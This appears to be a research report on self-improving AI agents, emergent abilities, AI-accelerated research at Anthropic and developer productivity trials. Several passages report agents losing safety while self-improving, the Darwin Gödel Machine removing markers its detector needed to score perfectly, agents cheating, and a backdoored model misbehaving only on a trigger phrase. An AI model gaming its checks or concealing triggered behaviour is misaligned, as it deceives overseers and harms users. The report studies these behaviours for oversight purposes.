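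*RSI Arena* (2026) compares how well agents from several developers can post-train the same Nvidia base model into a working assistant. All ten of the leading models tested succeeded. GPT-6 Astra did best, closing a median of 76% of the gap to Nvidia's own assistant across 12 benchmarks. The agents then had three more days to train their assistants further, using votes from people who had compared the assistants. Eight of the ten assistants rose in users' ratings, but their benchmark scores improved only modestly and with no clear link to the ratings.

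| Experiment | Who set the goal and the score | Whether gains lasted | Safety measured alongside skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Researchers, using coding benchmarks | Grew over 80 cycles and carried over to other models | Researchers monitored code changes but gave no safety score |
| SEAL | Researchers, using questions with known answers | Levelled off after two rounds; earlier learning faded | No |
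| AlphaEvolve | Google staff, using automatic evaluators | Scheduling rule in use for over a year | Checks of correctness only |
| Anthropic's April study | Researchers, using hidden correct answers | Transferred unevenly; no clear gain in production | Researchers recorded cheating by the agents |
| *RSI Arena* | Researchers, using benchmarks and users' votes | Eight of ten rose in a second round | Yes; one model complied with more harmful requests |

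### Safety lost during self-improvement

A safety test result applies to the version of the system that was tested. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) therefore separates changes that affect only the current task from those that persist or shape later updates. Several groups have tested agents before and after persistent changes, and most found that safety declined.

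Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that changed their memory, workflow, tools or weights. One coding agent initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. It then spent three rounds writing notes that summarised strategies from ordinary programming tasks, and with those notes available it refused 54.4%. In another test, a system optimised a different agent's workflow for coding, and that agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow, which produced three solutions and chose among them, looked harmless, but it tended to prefer the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

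The decline can also be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, so a test at that point would have given no warning. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. Its safety had collapsed by round 60.

Changes to a model's weights have similar effects. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed models from three families through 500 steps of self-training by two methods, one of them Absolute Zero. Refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%, mostly in the first 200 steps. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that every model it tested became less safe after learning from harmless tasks alone, although models that started out safer, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, declined less.

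Agents that improve themselves often become more capable and more harmful at the same time, so a developer who measures only capability would see a success. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), agents that wrote reusable skills for themselves became more useful in 15 of 21 settings and did more harm on malicious tasks in 17.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) measured task completion and safety in simulated personal assistants that could rewrite their instructions, memory or tools. Self-editing raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%. The edited agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and unedited copies failed none, but this exaggerates the difference because the researchers had searched for tasks on which the unedited agent was safe and the edited one was not. Across every version of the tasks they tried, the edited agents failed 32% of the time and the unedited ones 24%.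 This comparison is fairer, although these versions still came from a search for failures.

Some of the faults were easy to miss, such as a tool one agent wrote that hid private details only on request instead of by default. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe cases. It caught about 90% of the harm from changed instructions or memory but only 55% of the harm from changed tools, because an agent's reasoning can be harmless even when the tool it runs is faulty.

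Other remedies have restored only part of the lost safety. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training for a model that had trained itself raised its score on a safety benchmark from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before the self-training.

Careful developers also experiment with self-improving agents, so the existence of such an agent is weak evidence of an oversight gap. It would be more informative to know whether its developer repeats the safety tests after each change and can reject it. A loop could extend Yang and colleagues' rule for mathematics to safety by discarding any update that makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests. The agent would have to be unable to interfere with the test, because the Darwin Gödel Machine got its perfect score by removing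 the markers that its detector needed.

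## Abilities that appear without being predicted

People chose the score that each of these self-improving agents pursued, but when developers train a new and larger model, they also find abilities that nobody aimed for. This matters for control because a company can't prepare safeguards against an ability it doesn't expect. Since 2022, researchers have argued over whether these abilities arrive suddenly or only seem to because of how tests are scored.

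### Smooth progress and sudden scores

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and researchers call its error on this task the loss. The loss falls along a regular curve as developers add computing power. That curve has held as scale has grown more than ten-million-fold, so developers can forecast the loss of a model before building it.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) pointed out that many useful skills do not improve steadily as models grow. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay at the level of guessing over a wide range of model sizes, then climb steeply. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums until they reached 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did not start to climb until 68 billion.

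Experts can mistake a lack of improvement for a lasting limit, as one case described by Wei and colleagues shows. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance because it was larger, without the redesign they had proposed. Wei and colleagues also warned that the size at which an ability appears isn't fixed, since better training data can let a smaller model gain it.

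They also questioned the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers can hide steady progress. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this the main explanation and argued that emergent abilities might be a "mirage". According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, they found that all-or-nothing scores jump while the probabilities a model gives to individual tokens improve smoothly. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) shows this with a formula, in which a score of the form xⁿ can appear to leap while x rises steadily.

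Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and is marked correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Tokens right, on average | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 of 20 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 16 of 20 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 of 20 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 of 20 | 36% |
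| 99% | 19.8 of 20 | 82% |

On a test of 100 questions, the model at 70% would probably score zero, and the model at 80% would score about one. Someone who saw only those scores would conclude that the ability was missing, but counting correct tokens would show that it was developing. Real mistakes tend to cluster, which makes the rise in scores more gradual than in the table but doesn't eliminate it.

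### Whether the scoring explains everything

Wei and colleagues had already seen a difficulty with this explanation, because scores also climb suddenly on multiple-choice tests, where one mistake cannot spoil a long answer. On six emergent tasks, they found the loss improved even at model sizes where the test score stayed near chance. That fits Schaeffer's account, but it did not let them predict the model size at which the score would start to rise.

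Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that some scores improve smoothly because they measure the wrong thing. For example, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. On a four-option test with the correct answers evenly spread, a model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, even though its answers don't depend on the question any more than the first model's do.

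They conclude that an ability appears when the loss falls below a threshold, and that the threshold remains even when abilities are scored continuously. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their new definition of an emergent ability as one that models with a higher loss lack and models with a lower loss have. Because developers can forecast the loss, this would make emergence more predictable, but only for someone who already knew the threshold. The same paper quotes a different objection from Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from the examples in a prompt.

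An all-or-nothing score is often the right way to judge what an AI system can do unsupervised. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number does not reach its recipient, and a program with one wrong character may not run. Usefulness can therefore jump even when the underlying skill improves smoothly, and the jump is steeper for tasks with more steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes would finish a 32-step task about 3% of the time. At 95% per step it would finish 19% of the time, and at 99%, 72%. Schaeffer and colleagues may be right about why a score jumps, but the jump can still matter a great deal to anyone who relies on the agent being unable to finish a task.

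### Attempts to predict the jumps

If the underlying skill improves smoothly, researchers should be able to measure it in small models and work out when a larger one will cross the threshold. They usually predict the loss from the computing power, then predict the test score from the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked the second step on 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores jumped, fell, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

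Small changes in method also altered the results. A test of common-sense questions gave an erratic curve in one study and a clean one in another. The two studies used several of the same collections of training text but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues drew on two existing projects, and they acknowledge that better techniques may make prediction more reliable. In 2025, a developer would have had to check that a particular skill was predictable before trusting a forecast of it.

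Jumps in ability remain hard to predict in 2026. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that smaller models all perform alike, so forecasters cannot extrapolate a jump from their scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple curve in controlled conditions but frequently departs from it in realistic ones. This is partly because post-training can bring out latent abilities, so two models trained with similar computing power may perform very differently.

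Whether an ability appears also depends partly on chance. Training starts from random numbers, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites evidence that models of the same size may either solve a task reliably or fail it entirely, depending on those numbers. The share that succeed grows with size. The paper examined ten training runs at each of five sizes and traced the sudden gains to the moment when a model learns which earlier words to use for the task. If three runs in ten succeed at a given size, the best forecast for the next run is a 30% chance of success, even if average performance improves smoothly with size. A company that trains its largest model only once sees just one of the possible outcomes. The models in this study had at most 410 million parameters, so it does not establish how much chance matters in far larger ones.

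### Two jumps in hacking ability

In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them. A month later it announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon METR could only estimate as 16 hours or more. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compared the two models on Firefox flaws that had been fixed in a later version. Opus 4.6 had produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

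Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model for this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws. The explanation is plausible, because repairing a flaw requires understanding how it could cause harm. But it is the developer's own account, and the word "explicitly" does not rule out security problems in the model's general programming training.

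In another of Anthropic's tests, the apparent size of the jump depended heavily on the score used. Its researchers ran models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source software and graded the worst crash on a scale from one to five. Opus 4.6 reached the two lowest grades roughly 250 to 275 times, and Mythos Preview did so 595 times, a little more than twice as often. At the top grade, which means complete control of the program, the count rose from zero for Opus 4.6 to ten for Mythos Preview.

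Outside evidence also indicates that the advance was substantial. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found a major advance in developing attacks from known flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested Mythos Preview in April and called it a step up over earlier models at a time when cyber skills were already improving rapidly.

The institute also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts and a previously unsolved attack on an industrial control system in three of ten. AISI concluded that notable jumps in ability do not always require a new model release. Outsiders who watch only for launches can therefore miss them.

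The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a large organisation's network whose design had passed a security review. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no deliberate way in, so a model has to find its own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute considers this consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for the two newer models.

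EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts behind "every completed run". GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. Twelve runs is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about one time in twenty. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its true success rate could have been as high as about 22%, since a model with that rate would fail all 12 about one time in twenty.

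The conditions favoured the attacking models. The institute tested them with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, though these would be on for the public, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, so the results may overstate how well they would do from the planned starting point. The models still had to find a route that no one had placed there.

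The improvement looks less abrupt on a test with more gradations. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports results on 226 challenges of varying difficulty that use real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). These results suggest that Sol was a weaker attacker than its successor, whereas its record on Zero Energy made it look like no threat to a well-secured network.

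### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Training can also cause unpredicted changes that are not gains in ability. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responded to a request for code with insecure code and did not mention the flaw. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. The researchers chose questions that brought out the effect, so the 20% figure does not predict how often it would occur in ordinary use.

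In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on the same kind of code did not produce the broad change in this case, so the flaws alone were not responsible. One interpretation is that the model in the original experiment learned to act like an assistant that would secretly harm a user, and carried this over to other subjects.

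The researchers also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

This finding is more directly relevant to control than a jump in a hacking score. Developers often give a finished model extra training for one purpose, and testing only for that purpose would have missed the change. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising each of a list of possible results would be. The researchers rated the actual findings as highly surprising, which is better evidence that the findings were unexpected than experts' recollections after the fact.

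### What a surprise measures

A poor forecast can make a new ability surprising as easily as a fast-improving model can. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". The institute has tracked these skills since 2023, so its mistake is more informative than a lay reader's surprise. Still, the test's fixed barrier may have contributed to the surprise. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute's earlier estimates of cyber ability were consistent with METR's finding that software ability had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. Growth that fast can carry a model past a fixed barrier within one or two releases without any break in the trend.

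A single surprise, like the use of synthetic data, is weak evidence that oversight is failing, and a record of forecasts would be better evidence. Suppose that before testing a new model, a company predicts a range for each of ten results and is 90% confident in each range. It should expect about one result to fall outside its range. Four results above their ranges would be very unlikely by chance, at least if the results were independent, and would give the company reason to build a wider margin into its safeguards.

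Surprise at a new ability also gives no advance warning, because it comes only after the model exists. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra the month before.

Rare successes can provide some warning, as Opus 4.6's two working attacks might have done, but finding them takes many attempts. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a tester needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a success. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 3,000 runs at that price would cost about $500,000. The warning may also be short. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two months before it announced Mythos Preview.

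## Company records of AI speeding up AI research

If AI does more of the work of building each new model, future warnings could be even shorter than the two months before Mythos Preview. Outsiders can test a finished model, but only the company has records of how its staff built it. Anthropic published some of its records in *When AI builds itself*, and from August to October 2026 it let METR examine many more.

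### Counting code

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

Either share shows who wrote the code, not how well anyone checked it.

Anthropic also counts how much code each engineer merges per day. This stayed level from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and reached eight times the old level in the second quarter of 2026. The two figures give a rough check on each other. If Claude wrote 80% of the new total, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times everything an engineer used to write. Engineers now mostly direct and review, so they are unlikely to be writing more code than before, and Claude's true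 share is probably well above 80%. Anthropic acknowledges that it misses some of Claude's code when measuring this share, and that the code not credited to Claude includes files that other software generates automatically.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have attempted. In April 2026 Claude produced over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so the fixes did not save it four years of labour.

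Code output is rising elsewhere too. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about a billion code changes in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. An AI company's code output could therefore rise steeply even if its research had not sped up much.

### From eight times the code to a faster researcher

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more a researcher achieves after producing eight times as much code. He starts from a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas, in which output depends on two inputs and increasing only one of them brings diminishing returns. If M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI, then

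researcher uplift = M^β

With M at 8 and β at one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The rest of the job, such as thinking, interpreting results and talking to colleagues, is no faster in this model. The uplift depends little on how well extra code is assumed to make up for a shortage of the other work, but it depends a good deal on β, which Kwa fixed at one half for simplicity. If coding had taken 30% of researchers' time, the uplift would be about 1.9, and if it had taken 70%, about 4.3.

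AI-written code may also be wordier. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much useful code. When Kwa also assumed that AI speeds up important code less than trivial code, the uplift fell to between 1.8 and 2.1. His central estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that some colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

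He doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was probably already writing most of the code, and it more than tripled in the following two quarters. The newer models would have had to be far wordier than the earlier ones to explain that increase, and in his experience they are not.

### Running experiments and choosing them

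Anthropic gives every new model the same test of research engineering. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and must make it run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

The size of these speed-ups depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as gains in real training. Gains can be much smaller on code that engineers have already refined. At Google, AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Comparing models is more informative because they all start from the same code, but the comparison covers only tasks where someone else has set the goal and a computer can measure success.

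Anthropic tested AI models' research judgment on 129 moments from real work sessions in early 2026. In each, a researcher was investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and chose a direction that turned out to be a detour. Anthropic showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the AI's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

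This does not mean that Mythos Preview has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff, because the company deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen poorly. The judge also knew how the human's idea had worked out but not how the model's would have. On 127 other moments, when the human's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's decisions were split evenly between the two kinds, a model with success rates of 64% and 20% would beat the human about 42% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models were tested on the same selection of moments. With 129 cases, though, chance could shift either figure by eight or nine points.

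Anthropic's records of everyday use are harder to interpret. On its most open-ended programming tasks, Claude Code's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Here too, a Claude model judges success, counting a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Over the past year, staff have also corrected the agent and taken over from it less and less often. The agent has very likely improved. But people who stop looking for mistakes also make fewer corrections, so these measures could keep improving even as oversight weakened. Oversight retrospectives, which count defects found later, would help distinguish a better agent from weaker oversight.

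Google reports savings from AlphaEvolve, and OpenAI reports results on tasks that its employees assign. Neither can be converted into Anthropic's measures, a share of code and a multiple of past output, so these records cannot show which company's research AI has accelerated most.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

All of these records describe parts of the work. Whether the models themselves are improving faster matters more for the pace of AI development, and METR investigated this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of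 training, staffing and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

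Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. METR says in the report that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could list what it had seen but not show it, and it warned that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

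METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Bot Mutiny also reports that one team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic's own interests are mixed. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026, Associated Press) reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like fast progress. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also just called on the industry to slow down.

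### The index behind the estimate

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. A plain average would not work, because developers test each model on a different selection of benchmarks and old benchmarks become too easy. The index instead uses item-response theory, as Nguyen and Fithian did for time horizons, to place models and benchmarks on one scale:

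expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

Here k sets how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with ability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a k of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 88%. Given enough overlapping results, a computer can find the abilities and difficulties that best fit the scores. On Epoch AI's public scale, Google's Gemini 3 Pro stood at about 154 in late 2025, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4.

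*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary, reports that Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. To measure acceleration, analysts plot scores against dates and fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen time. The speed-up is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the speed-up would be 1.9, the same ratio as METR's main result.

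METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that ratio. As Brinsa explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

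The ratio also assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps in both cases. Epoch AI describes its method as "just an early attempt" at joining benchmarks together.

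Nearly solved benchmarks make this worse, and METR notes that Anthropic has more and more of them. In the example above, raising a score from 50% to 50.5% corresponds to 0.2 points of ability, but from 99% to 99.5% it corresponds to 7 points. A few faulty questions could therefore change a strong model's estimated ability more than a real improvement would.

Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an observer looking only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal models that followed it make this argument harder to maintain, and they raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who plot only released models would have recognised the change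 later.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Progress has sped up by this much before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that growth in the best scores on its public index accelerated by 90% around April 2024, and it links the change to reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. A ratio of 1.9 could therefore come from human researchers finding a better way to train models. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have raised the ratio by making the following year look faster.

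METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, did not cause the recent acceleration. It believes that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but attributes about 80% of the acceleration at the time of its assessment to AI. On that estimate, if progress was twice as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR describes the 80% as a guess with substantial uncertainty, and readers cannot see much of the evidence behind it.

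Anthropic's staff disagreed about the main cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. His argument concerns the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas. If AI lets researchers propose and code more experiments, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to run them. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

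software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI quadrupled effective labour and the company quadrupled its research compute to match, progress would be four times as fast. The extra labour alone would make it 2.1 times as fast and the extra compute alone 1.9 times, so AI would account for only a little over half of the speed-up.

This argument relies on incentives, and a company may be unable to get as many chips as it wants. How to divide the credit between AI and the extra compute is also partly a choice, since Anthropic might not have bought that compute if AI had not made it useful. But the distinction matters for control, because governments can limit research compute more easily than how researchers use AI.

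### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because progress doesn't depend only on their labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI has sped researchers up about tenfold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her argument has four steps.

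1. Overall progress has doubled because of AI. This is METR's central estimate, with AI receiving nearly all of the credit.
2. Algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. If each used to supply half of the growth, progress ran at 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Doubling it with no change in the growth of training compute requires 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of the growth, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3.
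3. Labour must have increased by the square of that number. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and she assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally. Progress then depends on the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.
4. The requirement grows over time. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and each new one takes more work. After several months at the higher pace, she estimates, researchers need about ten times the labour.

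She means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in one day. That is a larger speedup than nine extra colleagues would usually provide, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Informal polls of Anthropic staff gave a similar figure of about twelve, though people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

Each step follows from the one before, but squaring magnifies any error in the first step. The table applies Cotra's second and third steps to different starting points, assuming that algorithms accounted for between half and two-thirds of past growth.

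| Speed-up in overall progress due to AI | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Increase in labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.5 times | 1.8 to 2 times | 3.1 to 4 times |
| 1.8 times | 2.2 to 2.6 times | 4.8 to 6.8 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

The figures of 1.3 and 3 are the ends of the range that would not have surprised METR. If AI is credited with 80% of a doubling, the figure is 1.8, and if it is credited with half, the figure is 1.5, so on Tadepalli's view the answer is below four. Growth in experiment compute would lower the answer further. If Anthropic's researchers had twice as much compute as the old trend would have given them, the labour needed would fall by half in every row.

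Kwa reached a much lower number in July. Using Greenblatt's formula with research compute unchanged, he calculated that doubling the speed of research would take about 3.5 times the labour, and that an uplift of 2.8 would make research about 1.8 times as fast. Most of the difference arises because he did not take Cotra's second step, which goes from doubling the speed of research to doubling the improvement in finished models. If her step is right but labour matters slightly more than compute, as in Greenblatt's formula, doubling that improvement would take 5.3 to 7.4 times the labour.

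Cotra's figure also assumes that each point on the index represents a fixed percentage increase in effective compute, which is uncertain because the spacing of the scale is disputed. A reasonable range is therefore about two to ten times, with tenfold near the top unless the true acceleration exceeds two. Even the lower end would be a large change in how fast researchers can work.

### Faster research still needs researchers

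METR's result does not show that AI is improving itself without people. Bot Mutiny reports that AI systems could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. Cotra's tenfold figure is likewise an estimate of how much AI speeds up human researchers, who still choose what to work on.

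She also finds that if better models speed up researchers, who then build better models sooner, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that full automation of AI research is closer than he had believed, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. That would require extra labour to keep speeding up progress even if computing power stayed the same. The recent doubling is evidence against the view that a shortage of experiment compute would cancel most of the benefit, but such a shortage could still slow progress later. Some algorithms may also show their benefits only in larger training runs, in which case progress would depend on more chips however many AI researchers a company had.

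Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the search was. The finding also rests mainly on tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI cautions that harder-to-verify work may not have sped up as much, and choosing a research direction is an example of such work.

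The assessment measured the speed of research, not the quality of its oversight. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Speed still matters for oversight because, if models really are improving twice as fast, they now improve as much during a three-month safety review as they used to in six months.

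## Surveys and productivity trials

Cotra's tenfold estimate drew some support from informal polls of Anthropic staff. Polls are cheap and can cover models that outsiders have never used. But people can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them, as METR found when it timed programmers at work.

### Slower, but feeling faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR. They paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to do their normal work on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, AI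 could not look helpful merely by producing longer code or splitting one job into several.

Between February and June 2025, the programmers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The table applies the predictions and the result to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

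| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

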